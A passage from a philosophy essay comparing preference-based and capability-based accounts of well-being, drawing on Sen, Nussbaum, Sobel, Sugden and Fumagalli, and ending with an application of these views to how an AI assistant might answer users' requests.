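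Even where we can work out the ranking from Bob's preferences, those preferences do not explain why the ranking matters. Costella adopts Scanlon's idea that being able to express oneself is valuable, but Bob may have no interest in it. A preferentist holds that an opportunity for self-expression is good for Bob only if he wants one.

### Wanting to have a choice

The simplest reply to Sen is that people often want to have a choice. As we saw with meta-preferences, Jayamma might want other jobs to be open to her, so that she carries bricks because it suits her and not because she has no alternative. Sen's own way of describing options allows this reply. He writes x/S for choosing x from the set S, so fasting is "not eating, when food is available" and starving is "not eating, when there is none". A preference theorist can then value each description separately. If fasting is worth 10 to someone,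 eating normally 7 and starving 2, then taking away her food while she fasts is a loss of 8 to her. This calculation doesn't require counting options or consulting anyone else's preferences.

Redescribing options also weakens the usual tests of consistent choice. Economists normally expect someone who chooses x from a large set to choose it from any smaller set that still contains x. Sen might read *The Times* when every newspaper is available, but refuse it if the government banned the rest. His choices are consistent if reading the only permitted newspaper is a different option from choosing it over others. But if we define options by the set they are chosen from, every change to the set changes the options in it, so the test rules nothing out. We cannot infer from consistency alone which differences people care about, so we have to find that out another way.

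A more basic difficulty is that some people don't want the choice. Sen's example works because the person wants to *fast*, which requires food she can refuse. Someone who only wants an empty stomach before an operation will not mind if no food is available.

### What people pay for, and what they avoid

Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries to test whether they value freedom of choice for its own sake. Participants compared the health insurance plans of two imaginary patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who needed a low-risk operation and four days in hospital. Each plan offered one or more hospitals, with scores out of 100 for staff and comfort. For each of fifteen pairs of plans, participants said which patient had more freedom, which hospital was best and which plan was better overall. Participants counted as valuing freedom for its own sake if they preferred the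 plan they thought gave more freedom even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's.

Over 80 per cent of participants did this at least once, but with fifteen comparisons, a single careless answer could be enough. A better measure is how often they did it when their earlier answers made it possible, which was 48 per cent of the time.

The individual answers show that many people separate freedom from welfare, as Sen recommends. In one comparison, one plan offered a single hospital that scored higher for both staff and comfort than any of the three hospitals in the other plan. About 73 per cent of participants thought the patient with three hospitals had more freedom, but only 28 per cent thought he had the better plan. In another comparison, both plans included the same two good hospitals, and one plan added a third that scored just 20 for staff and 30 for comfort. Of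 the participants, 55 per cent said the extra hospital gave the patient more freedom, but only 25 per cent thought it made his plan better, and 28 per cent preferred the plan without it.

Access to a bad hospital would be of little use even if a person's tastes changed, so participants who preferred the larger plan seem to have valued choice itself. But they were judging plans for strangers, and they answered the question about freedom just before saying which plan was better overall, which may have influenced their overall judgment. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people think an insurer should offer than of what they would give up to have more options themselves.

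Ferreira and colleagues also discuss laboratory experiments in which people choose for themselves. Some of these, including a 2014 experiment by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, found that participants would pay to make their own decisions when interacting with others could reduce their right to do so. This supports the view that people care about more than what they end up with. But someone may pay to keep another person from deciding for her without wanting more options to choose from.

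Other participants preferred fewer options. In a 2018 experiment by Séverine Toussaert, more than a quarter preferred to remove tempting options from the set they would later choose from. In 2020, Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux found that people valued a set of options less than their favourite option in it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. These results conflict with the standard rule that a set is worth as much as its best option, and with Kreps's assumption that a larger set is never worse. But Ferreira and colleagues note that participants who chose a smaller set kept their freedom overall, because they made that choice themselves. The findings therefore would not justify an official in removing people's options without asking them.

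A preference theorist can say that extra options are good for people who want them and bad for people who would rather not have them. That seems right about a hospital someone wants nearby but never uses, and about a temptation someone would rather not face. A capability theorist can mostly agree, because protecting the central opportunities on Nussbaum's list does not imply that more options always make people better off.

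### Options nobody asks for

The two views disagree when someone loses an important option that she has no use for. Suppose the owner of a kiln will train any woman who asks to mould bricks. One of the carriers has thought it over, knows she will never want to mould, and does not care whether she could. The owner then bars women from moulding. She has not lost insurance against changing her mind, and the ban does not frustrate any wish to have the choice. Costella could say that she has lost a chance to express herself, if something she cares about favours moulding, and Baber could appeal to preferences she might easily have had. Neither answer makes it very plausible that the ban has made her own life much worse.

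The carrier still has a complaint against the ban, because the owner has excluded her for being a woman. Foster makes a similar point about Jill. If society closes off careers it thinks unsuitable for women, we may judge the outcome differently even if Jill gets the job she would have chosen anyway. The carrier's complaint does not depend on how much the lost option was worth to her. So it better supports the view that society owes people certain opportunities than the view that every unused opportunity improves their lives.

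Officials cannot pay to keep every option open, so they also have to decide which ones to fund. If they rely on insurance value, they will fund the options people are likely to want later, and if they rely on people's wish for choice, they will fund the ones people ask for. Where women have grown up expecting little, both policies may leave out training as moulders, because few women will ask for it or predict that they will want it. To include it, an official has to judge that the option of skilled work is valuable. Someone who calls a preference for skilled work "reasonable" is making the same judgement, and a ranking based only on what these women want now, or will come to want, could not replace it.

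## Well-being, agency and the scope of preferences

A woman who knows she will always carry bricks may still want the kiln owner to train other women as moulders. If he does, she gets something she cares about, perhaps very much, but it isn't obvious that her own life goes any better. Sen distinguishes what she cares about from what is good for her, and thinks both matter. A single preference ranking does not make this distinction.

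### Sen's four categories

Sen (1985), in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, looks at people from two perspectives. *Well-being* concerns how well a person's own life is going. *Agency* concerns all the goals she has reason to pursue, which may include other people's welfare or a political cause. In Sen's view, neither perspective can "subsume" the other. He also distinguishes what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* explains that he later combined the two distinctions into a grid of four concepts, to clear up an ambiguity in how people used "capability".

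Suppose Asha is at home beside a river one cold night when a stranger's boat capsizes. She could stay indoors, but she rows out and saves him. She breaks her wrist and loses six weeks' wages.

| | What she achieves | What she is free to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | She is injured and short of money | She could have stayed warm and safe |
| Agency | The man she wanted to save is alive | She could save him, because she had a boat |

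The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies capabilities as the freedom to achieve well-being. Agency enters only in broader uses of the capability approach. A defender of preferences who wants to capture everything Sen cares about therefore has to account for agency as well as the capabilities on Nussbaum's list.

A gain in agency freedom can make a person worse off. Suppose Asha bought her boat last month, and that a safe night at home is worth 8 to her own well-being when she can't help anyone on the river. Rowing out to help and getting hurt is worth 5. Because she is the kind of person who would go, having the boat lowers her well-being that night from 8 to 5.

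Her freedom to achieve well-being may shrink too. She can still stay indoors, but she would now know she had let a man drown, and a safe night with that on her conscience might be worth only 6. The best night available to her would then fall from 8 to 6, even though she has gained an option and lost none. She may still be very glad she bought the boat.

### Parfit's stranger

Preference theories have trouble with such cases because people can want almost anything. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. If getting what we want is always good for us, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Idealizing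 his preferences would not avoid this result, since he would presumably still want the recovery if he knew all about the disease.

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, calls an account of well-being *inclusive* if it counts everything a person prefers, all things considered, and *exclusive* if it leaves some preferences out. An inclusive account makes self-sacrifice hard to describe. Asha knew the risks and chose freely, so she preferred the rescue, and on an inclusive account it was therefore better for her. This implies that she gave up nothing, on balance, by going, because she cared so much about the stranger that his survival did her more good than the broken wrist did her harm.

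Heathwood replies that we could add up all the desires an outcome satisfies, instead of asking which outcome a person prefers. Asha most wanted to save the man, but over the next six weeks her injury frustrates dozens of other desires, so the rescue may leave her with less satisfaction in total. This makes self-sacrifice possible, although it still implies that the recovery was good for Parfit. Harsanyi and Baber cannot use this reply, because they judge what is better for someone by how she ranks the alternatives when well informed, and Asha ranks the rescue first.

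An inclusive account can also penalise people for being fair. Sobel borrows a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which Iago wants a whole cake. Desdemona would gladly eat all of it if the rest would go to waste, but she thinks an equal division is fairest. If we split the difference between their preferences, Iago gets three quarters. Suppose Desdemona also believes that morality requires splitting the difference, and so comes to prefer this division. Splitting the difference again leaves her an eighth, and repeating the process leaves her a sixteenth and eventually almost nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow admitted that penalising altruists hardly seemed reasonable, but said he found it hard to state a coherent position.

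The same thing could happen at a family meal. If a wife wants everyone to eat equally and her husband wants most of the food for himself, a compromise between their preferences gives him the larger share. Sen and Nussbaum usually explain a woman's small share by saying that she has learned to want little. But this wife may be as hungry as her husband and have no false beliefs, so better information would not help her. She gets less because the compromise counts her preference for equal shares as if it were a smaller appetite.

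### Which preferences are about oneself?

The obvious remedy is to count only the preferences that concern a person's own good, but philosophers have not found a reliable way to identify them.

John Stuart Mill set aside preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation, and Railton also counts only non-moral ones. This excludes Desdemona's wish for a fair division. But many unselfish preferences have little to do with morality. People want their country or their department to do well, beyond anything they gain from it themselves. David Sobel imagines wanting to maximise the well-being of everyone called David, which would be neither a moral aim nor a direct benefit to him. The restriction can also exclude too much. Heathwood points out that some people deeply want justice, and it seems wrong to deny that they can benefit when justice is done.

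Sidgwick considered only what a man wants "for himself", not what he wants out of benevolence. That would exclude Jayamma's wish for her children to do well, if she wants it purely for their sake, though most parents would say that their children's success makes their own lives better. Limiting preferences in this way also comes close to assuming an answer to the question of which preferences bear on a person's own well-being. Sobel notes that Griffin's account of which preferences count is openly circular.

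Mark Overvold tried to be more exact about which desires bear on a person's well-being. On his view, a desire does so only if what she wants could not be the case at a given time unless she existed at that time. The stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, so the recovery does not benefit Parfit. But a woman's wish for her husband to be happy meets this condition, since she cannot have a husband without existing. Overvold therefore adds that the person must want the outcome because of her own involvement in it.

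Many desires concern both ourselves and other people, and the philosopher Thomas Carson observes that we would have to subtract the part that is only about other people. If Asha's wish for someone to save the man has a strength of 7 and her wish to save him herself has a strength of 9, only the difference of 2 would count towards her well-being.

Even so, Overvold's test makes mistakes in both directions. It counts keeping a promise toward a person's well-being because she cannot keep it without existing, but we usually think of keeping a promise as a duty, not as a way of doing well for oneself. A football fan may want her team to win more than she wants almost anything for herself, yet the test gives the win no weight because the team could win without her. Counting people's aims instead of their desires does not help, since the fan is only watching.

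Another possibility is to count a satisfied preference toward well-being only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. Parfit then gains nothing from a recovery he never hears about, while the fan benefits from the win she sees. But some people think that a husband's secret affair harms his wife even if she never finds out and it changes nothing else she cares about. The requirement also doesn't solve the problem of self-sacrifice, because Asha knows that the man is alive.

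Heathwood also suggests counting only desires for things that truly appeal to the person, not things she is merely disposed to pursue. On this view, she may benefit from doing her duty if she embraces it, but not if she does it grudgingly. This is more flexible than excluding every moral desire, and it fits many ordinary judgements about sacrifice. However, it would count Meera's service as a benefit to her as soon as she became enthusiastic about it, even though her parents raised her to serve. One could also follow Lukas, whom Heathwood cites, and accept that the stranger's recovery was good for Parfit.

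### What should others promote for her sake?

Suppose we had a perfect test for which of a person's preferences concern her well-being. Sobel asks why other people should then give weight only to her well-being, when she may care more about something else. He compares this to a waiter who asks what you want. You say salad. The waiter then asks what you would want if health didn't matter, and you say ice cream. If he brings the ice cream and insists he is only following your wishes, he has ignored your view about which of your wishes he should follow.

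A moral theory that promotes only well-being has a similar fault. If someone alone on a desert island cared about something more than her own well-being, the theory would forbid her to pursue it, even though nobody else was affected.

Sobel instead proposes the *autonomy principle*, which says that when we combine people's concerns to reach a moral decision, each person should decide which of her informed concerns will represent her, knowing how we will combine them with everyone else's. Desdemona thought we were asking how she would divide the cake if it were up to her. Once she learns that the procedure will account for fairness, she can honestly put forward her own taste for cake. Sobel admits that people might misstate their concerns to get a better result, and he has only a partial answer to this.

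Others think that well-being is already too broad a basis for claims on other people. Scanlon argues that even if someone would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, his claim to help with the monument is not as strong as his claim to help in getting food would be. Sobel replies that we can separate the size of a person's share from how he uses it. The man's devotion to the monument need not entitle him to more than anyone else, but it may be a good reason to let him spend his share on it.

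In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), which Sobel discusses, Sen objected to letting agency decide everything. He argued that society may have a special responsibility to prevent starvation without having an equal responsibility to help someone put up a statue of his hero. And if an idealist is ready to sacrifice himself for a cause, other people are not entitled to ignore his well-being just because the cause is not at risk.

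Sobel accepts that the case of the idealist is a powerful objection to his principle, but thinks it supports protecting people's basic needs, not their well-being as a whole. If an idealist would rather we save a rainforest than supply her with excellent coffee, we can reasonably give the coffee no weight, even if it would improve her life. So he suggests that basic needs might always count, and that each person should decide what else counts on her behalf.

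This brings him surprisingly close to Nussbaum, who would guarantee everyone a minimum and leave people free to live as they choose above it. He bases the minimum on what we owe to people who don't ask for it, and their informed preferences cannot be the reason for guaranteeing it.

Sobel distinguishes the idealist from someone who puts her own needs last because she thinks she is unworthy of attention. He says we can question whether her preference is autonomous, particularly if her society has treated her as second-class or as essentially a nurturer. That is a sensible thing to say about Meera, but it again relies on a filter that includes self-respect.

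### Whether all informed preferences add up to agency

A view that counts every informed preference comes close to capturing what Sen means by agency achievement, which is a person's success in pursuing all her considered goals. But a preference can be satisfied without the person doing anything. If a neighbour had reached the stranger first, Asha's wish for him to live would still have come true. If she also wanted to save him herself, a preference theorist can count that second preference as unsatisfied. Agency freedom is harder to capture, for the same reasons that it is hard to explain the value of options a person never takes.

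The larger problem is that a ranking which captures agency cannot also measure well-being. Asha ranks the rescue above staying at home, and that ranking correctly describes her goals. But an official deciding whether to replace her lost wages needs to know that the rescue left her worse off, and the ranking implies that it did not. A preference theorist could add a second ranking of what is good for her, but would need one of the disputed tests to construct it.

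In *The Standard of Living*, Sen uses his distinction between sympathy and commitment to separate agency achievement, well-being and the standard of living. Excluding commitments from agency achievement leaves well-being, and also excluding sympathies leaves the standard of living. If a friend's misery makes Asha miserable, her well-being falls, but her standard of living does not. However, the distinction does not give us a test for what belongs to well-being. An action counts as a commitment only if it does not benefit the person on balance, so we have to know what is good for her before we can tell which of her actions are commitments. Sobel adds that sympathy is often partly moral, since being pained by another person's pain can already be a way of responding to it morally.

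A capability theorist can also measure well-being by looking at functionings directly. Asha's wrist is broken and she is short of money, whatever she was trying to achieve. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat is undernourished, and an official can see this without working out how much she acted from love and how much from duty.

The scope problem returns when we choose which functionings count towards well-being. The Stanford entry's examples include caring for a child and donating money to charity, and rescuing a stranger is an activity of the same kind. If every worthwhile activity counted towards the well-being of the person doing it, the rescue might make up for Asha's injury, and would then no longer count as a sacrifice. Sen would count towards the standard of living only achievements rooted in the life a person leads, and not those that arise from her other objectives,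 though he concedes that even this criterion may be too permissive. The broken wrist clearly counts under it. The rescue is harder to classify, because it was part of Asha's life but she did it for someone else.

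## Incoherent preferences and the opportunity criterion

A preference theorist who separates Asha's own good from her other goals needs two rankings of her options, and some people may not have even one. Joe eats lunch at a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit salad. He takes whichever comes first along the counter, and would pay a little extra for it. His choices do not show which dessert is better for him. On an idealized-preference view, the better dessert is the one he would want if we corrected his mistakes, but this helps only if the corrections lead to a single answer.

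Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use Joe to argue that they may not. They also describe experiments in which real people behave much as he does. Students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, but students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. In another experiment, workers choosing free snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The choices look inconsistent, but we can't tell from that which price or snack was the mistake.

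### What a perfect reasoner would choose

The cafeteria example comes from Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who use it to defend gentle paternalism. Whoever runs the cafeteria has to put some dessert first, so she influences Joe whatever she does. Sunstein and Thaler want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", by working out what those customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this kind of reconstruction *preference purification*.

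Sometimes it works well. Infante and colleagues accept that people who overpay for identical electricity are making a mistake, because complicated tariffs hide which supplier is cheapest. Similarly, if Joe took the cake only because a pillar hid the fruit, we could move the pillar and see what he chose. But suppose he can see both desserts and knows exactly how each will taste and affect his health.

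Joe still has to weigh enjoyment against health. Suppose the cake scores 8 for enjoyment and 2 for health, and the fruit scores 4 and 7. If enjoyment has weight *w* and health has weight 1 − *w*, the cake is worth 6*w* + 2 and the fruit 7 − 3*w*, so the cake is better if *w* is above about 0.56. Perhaps seeing the cake first makes Joe think about pleasure and raises *w* to 0.65, while seeing the fruit first lowers it to 0.45. Better information could correct the scores but would not show which weight was mistaken. Some economists assume that a consumer has one true set of weights, which shifts of attention distort, but whether Joe has one is the question here.

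Joe isn't simply indifferent between the cake and the fruit, because he would pay extra for the fruit when it came first. If he were indifferent, a few cents off the cake should be enough to make him take it wherever it stood. It would be sensible to ask him what he prefers when he is away from the counter, but the question would have to mention one dessert before the other, and that order might also affect his answer.

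Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but without his limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner may recognise that a dessert's position does not affect its value, and so decline to say that the cake is better when it comes first. But his reasons may not determine which dessert is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the nearer one, and acting on it would not break any rule of reasoning. If we insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner can make one up, but it would be hard to claim that Joe had the same ranking all along.

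The statistician Leonard Savage found that two of his preferences together violated his own theory of rational choice. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. After picturing the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, he kept the first preference, reversed the second and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He could also have become consistent by keeping the second preference and reversing the first.

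### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues think economists overlook this problem because they picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but faults in the shell, such as inattention and weak will, prevent the person from acting on them. Psychologists can explain why Joe reaches for the nearer dessert, but nobody has explained what mental process would give his inner agent a settled preference for fruit.

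One candidate is the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2, as opposed to the fast, automatic thinking of System 1. But System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 has difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent ranking on its own.

Defenders of purification don't need to assume an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A theorist can require Joe's preferences to be consistent without claiming that a hidden part of his mind already has consistent ones. Harsanyi, for example, only makes a claim about what Joe would want in better conditions. The SuperReasoner example is therefore a more serious problem for Harsanyi than the charge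 of inventing an inner agent, because it suggests that there may be nothing in particular that Joe would want in those conditions.

Infante and colleagues accept that economists may make inconsistent preferences consistent for practical purposes. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. She might reasonably fit those answers to a consistent model to decide what to do, but she should not claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

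### Respecting only the choices that never vary

Another response is to give up looking for preferences behind people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call a dessert's place on the counter an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but that an official treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Let C(X, *d*) be the options a person is willing to choose from the set X under ancillary condition *d*. Then *x* is unambiguously better than *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if and only if

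*y* is not in C(X, *d*) for any X that contains both *x* and *y*, and any *d*

*x* is better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. When Joe can have either cake or fruit, he sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the fruit, so neither is better. If the cafeteria also sells jelly, and he never takes it when he could have cake or fruit, then both are better than jelly.

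How much this settles depends on how consistent Joe is. Ten desserts make 45 pairs. If he always takes whichever comes first, all 45 comparisons remain open. If he never takes jelly when anything else is available, we can rank jelly below the other nine desserts, but the other 36 comparisons remain open. Prices can reduce the uncertainty a little. If one person's valuations of a mug matched the two medians in the experiment, the mug would be better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but we could not say whether it was better than $5.

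Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps and would have officials "live with whatever ambiguity remains". They prove that rankings of this kind are never circular, and that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a person's choice. As a result, anything Joe chooses under some relevant condition counts as one of his best options. Sarala's small meals would also count as one of hers, since she chooses them every time. The method, which was designed for people whose choices vary, therefore doesn't help with deprived people who always choose the same thing.

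They would let officials disregard choices that people made when they were confused or could not take in the options. This covers the case of the pillar. But if Joe sees both desserts clearly, we need some other reason to disregard one of his choices. Fruit becomes unambiguously better if we ignore his choice when the cake comes first, and cake does if we ignore his choice when the fruit comes first. We cannot tell from his choices alone which one to ignore.

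Ancillary conditions can also be hard to identify. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car's color passes this test, but Sen's example of fasting fails it, because a person is not fasting if an official has decided that she will not eat. An official who used the test would therefore leave out the value of choosing for oneself.

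### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Robert Sugden thinks the value of choosing is the right place to start. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he argues that departures from standard rational choice theory are systemic, and that the best explanations of what people do may not involve coherent preferences at all. Economists have traditionally defended markets as a good way of satisfying preferences, so they need another defence if many people lack coherent preferences. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Sugden proposes one that does not require them.

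His book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) develops the idea. Sugden describes the options in a person's option set so that she can take exactly one of them. In the passages that Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, quotes, set A offers more opportunity than set B if

1. A contains every option in B, and
2. A also contains something else that the person "might conceivably want to choose".

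Sugden holds that more opportunity is better for a person than less, whatever her preferences are, consistent or not. If neither of two opportunity sets contains the other, he does not rank them.

A counter with cake and fruit is therefore better for Joe than one with only cake. The order makes no difference, because he has the same options either way. A counter with cake and fruit is neither better nor worse for him than one with cake and jelly.

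Sugden's view depends on the idea of a person as a *responsible agent*. Joe can be one without consistent preferences, as long as he identifies with his own past, present and future actions. He can regard both Monday's cake and Tuesday's fruit as his own choices. Suppose the staff rearrange the counter while he is in the queue, and he pays ten cents to exchange his cake for fruit and another ten cents to change back. He ends up with the same dessert and twenty cents less. Sugden thinks the opportunity to make such exchanges is still valuable, because Joe has done what he wanted at each moment.

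Sugden also rejects the question of what a well-meaning official should do for Joe. He addresses his recommendations to citizens, as people who might make agreements that benefit all of them. Joe may know that the counter influences him and still want the cafeteria to serve whatever he asks for.

### Opportunity without reasons to value it

This sounds a lot like the capability approach, because Sen and Sugden both value options that people never take, and neither measures a person's advantage by how satisfied she is. But Sen speaks of what people have reason to value, while Sugden holds that extra options are in a person's interests whether or not she has reason to prefer them. In a 2021 reply to critics, he adds that opportunity comes before welfare and before parts of it such as health, whereas Nussbaum includes bodily health on her list of central capabilities.

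The differences show up in some decisions the cafeteria might make:

| Decision | Unambiguous choice | Sugden's criterion | Capability approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the fruit before the cake | Undecided | No change in opportunity | No change in what Joe can eat |
| Stop selling fruit | No clear loss, since Joe takes cake instead | Worse for Joe | Worse if he can no longer eat healthily |
| Add a second flavour of jelly | No gain if he never takes it | Better, if he might conceivably want it | Probably no important gain |

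Avoiding judgements about what is worth having is attractive because nobody has to tell Joe that fruit matters more than jelly. But it is a serious limitation when one person's opportunities conflict with another's. A law that made the kiln owners train women would give Jayamma an option and take one away from the owners, who could no longer hire only men. Sugden wants arrangements that benefit each person separately, starting from what people already have, so his criterion doesn't support the law. Nussbaum can support it because she thinks seeking work on equal terms is a basic entitlement and excluding women is not.

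Sugden also doesn't entirely avoid judgements about what is reasonable. If every imaginable option counted, adding a thousand flavours of jelly would count as a thousand improvements to Joe's life. To count only the options he "might conceivably want", we have to decide what he might want. Fumagalli quotes an earlier paper on using the preferences people might have, in which Sugden conceded that he saw no way to avoid "contestable ideas" of what preferences are normal or reasonable. Economists who rank option sets by what a sensible person could prefer have the same difficulty.

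### Fumagalli's case against opportunity

Fumagalli argues that opportunity is no better than preferences as a basis for welfare economics. One of his objections is that for many pairs of option sets, neither contains the other, so Sugden's supporters often cannot say which of two policies offers more opportunity. Sugden suggests that real income can serve as a measure of opportunity under competition, but Fumagalli points out that markets often aren't competitive.

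He also doubts that more opportunity is always good for people. Extra options can make decisions more tiring and expose people to addiction. They can also leave everyone worse off when people's choices affect one another. If two people are cooperating and each gains the option to cheat, both may cheat and end up with less than before. Sugden could fairly answer that he is not trying to measure welfare, so more opportunity need not raise it. But Sugden also claims that more opportunity is in each person's interests, and the two people who ended up with less might reject that claim.

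Fumagalli also objects that people do not generally value opportunity for its own sake. This objection is less convincing, because many participants in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues preferred a health plan with more choice even though its best hospital was no better.

Fumagalli's strongest objection to Sugden concerns people who limit their own choices. Suppose Joe asks the cafeteria to refuse to sell him cake on weekdays. Sugden gives no value to the opportunity to restrict one's later opportunities, and thinks the cases where it is sensible to do so are exceptional. Fumagalli replies that such cases are common. It also seems arbitrary to identify Joe with the self who wants cake at the counter rather than the self who planned to avoid it. *Taking psychology seriously* likewise calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction, but argues that it draws on too little psychology.

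### Giving up full idealization

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends a narrower version of the preference view. He calls the appeal to fully idealized preferences "extreme (and untenable)" and relies on informed ones instead. On his view, satisfying a person's informed preferences is what makes her better off, and those preferences may rest on incomplete information or be partly inconsistent.

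He denies that this requires an inner rational agent. His conditions concern whether preferences are well informed and consistent, not what mental process produced them. He cites Bernheim, who uses people's choices to assess their welfare even though he accepts that they often combine their concerns only when they have to choose.

Fumagalli also thinks economists can often work out what people's informed preferences are. Eye-tracking can show whether Joe looked at the fruit, and a few factual questions can show whether he knows what is in the cake. If some of a person's choices form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, economists can rely on the person's other choices. Experiments also suggest that many people want to correct such cycles once they notice them. Where a person's valuations vary with the situation, economists can report a range of values.

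None of this would tell us which dessert Joe prefers if he has looked at both and answered every question correctly. Fumagalli can accept that, because he only needs informed preferences to settle enough comparisons to be useful. He concedes that the method may fail when inconsistency is widespread, but argues that it seldom is. That seems right for many everyday choices. Joe may have no settled preference between cake and fruit, but he prefers both to jelly, and he certainly prefers having lunch to going without.

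Fumagalli's reply to a related objection is weaker. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that the correct weights for costs and benefits are unavoidably subjective, so nobody else can work out how Joe should balance pleasure against health. Fumagalli answers that their argument seems to assume a radically subjective account of welfare, which faces serious objections. But if something other than Joe's own attitudes can make one weighting correct, his informed preferences don't fully determine what is good for him.

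Giving up ideal preferences also makes it harder to answer Sen and Nussbaum. Harsanyi could respond to a case of adaptation by appealing to fully idealized preferences, but Fumagalli can appeal only to preferences the person is able to form. This may be enough for Jayamma, who could try moulding bricks, but is less likely to be enough for Meera, whose preferences might depend on whether she is asked before or after going to school.

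### Which view incoherence favours

Joe's inconsistency does not in itself favour the capability approach. Sen and Nussbaum have no view about whether cake is better than fruit, and putting the fruit first leaves Joe with the same options. To recommend one order, a capability theorist would have to look at a functioning, such as Joe's health, and decide how far to promote it when he is free to choose either dessert. Sen's method may also be inconsistent, because he wants people to discuss which capabilities matter most. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements about their own lives depend on what has their attention at the time, so people who discussed health before income might choose different weights from people who discussed income first.

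The capability approach does have an advantage when people are inconsistent about something important. Suppose Joe ticks whichever box comes first on a form, and ticking one of the boxes would give up his only chance of medical treatment. His informed preferences may not settle whether he should keep that chance. Nussbaum can still say that he needs access to health care, and that a badly designed form should not deprive him of it. Sugden can agree that losing the option is bad for Joe, but if the clinic and the cafeteria depend on the same money, his criterion gives no reason to protect treatment before a second flavour of jelly.

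The modest informed-preference view seems the best preference-based way to judge how well Joe's life is going. It uses what we can find out about him and leaves a comparison open when he has no settled preference. Sugden's criterion is more useful for deciding whether to leave a choice to Joe, provided nobody else loses by it. But when an official must decide which opportunities to protect, and people's informed preferences give no clear answer, she needs some view of which opportunities matter most. Correcting Joe's mistakes would not give her one, though Nussbaum's list does.

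## Requests on which the standards would have an assistant act differently

An AI assistant answers requests, and each request states a preference. It seldom has to decide which opportunities a clinic or a kiln should provide. Developers guide its answers with documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. But a developer who wants an assistant to do what is good for a user still has to decide whether that means giving her what she asks for, what she would want if she knew more, what she wishes she wanted, or whatever leaves her able to do more with her life.

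Five adults each ask an assistant for help. Nina wants it to write her messages to her boyfriend. Tomas is taking a programming course, but he wants finished code and says he doesn't care about learning. Rosa cleans hotel rooms for very low pay and wants to stop minding. Joe wants one recommendation instead of a list. Anton wants to give away his savings and live as a hermit, and he knows what that life is like.

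| Request | Actual preferences | Idealized preferences | Meta-preferences | Capabilities | Idealized preferences and capabilities part if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina's messages | Write them | Write those she would still want to send on reflection | Write them, unless she wishes she relied on help less | Write them, but help her stay able to talk to him herself | She would knowingly leave all the talking to the assistant |
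| Tomas's code | Write it | Write it, unless he needs the skill for something he wants | Write it, unless he wishes he cared | Write it and offer to explain it | He would never want the skill |
| Rosa's job | Help her accept it | Check what she knows about her options, then help | Help her accept it | Check what she can really do, then help | She would still accept the job knowing everything |
| Joe's choice | Recommend one | Recommend one, unless the best option depends on values he hasn't settled | Recommend one, unless he wishes he chose for himself | Recommend one in small matters, give a range in large ones | He would hand over large decisions for good |
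| Anton's plan | Help | Help | Help | Help, and mention ways to keep a route back | He wants no route back |

For most versions of these requests, idealized preferences and capabilities lead to much the same reply. The replies differ mainly when a well-informed person is content to lose an ability or an option.

### Messages to a partner

People do make requests like Nina's. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, who came back for romantic messages 50 or more times in one conversation. Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

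A single message is an easy case. People have long asked friends for help with difficult letters, and Nina would probably still want help with an apology after thinking about it. By the hundredth message she might feel differently, because her boyfriend is getting to know her through messages that sound nothing like her. Meta-preferences matter if she is unhappy about the reliance itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the assistant, "I keep coming back to you even though I know I shouldn't". Writing more messages for that user would not help, because the user resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

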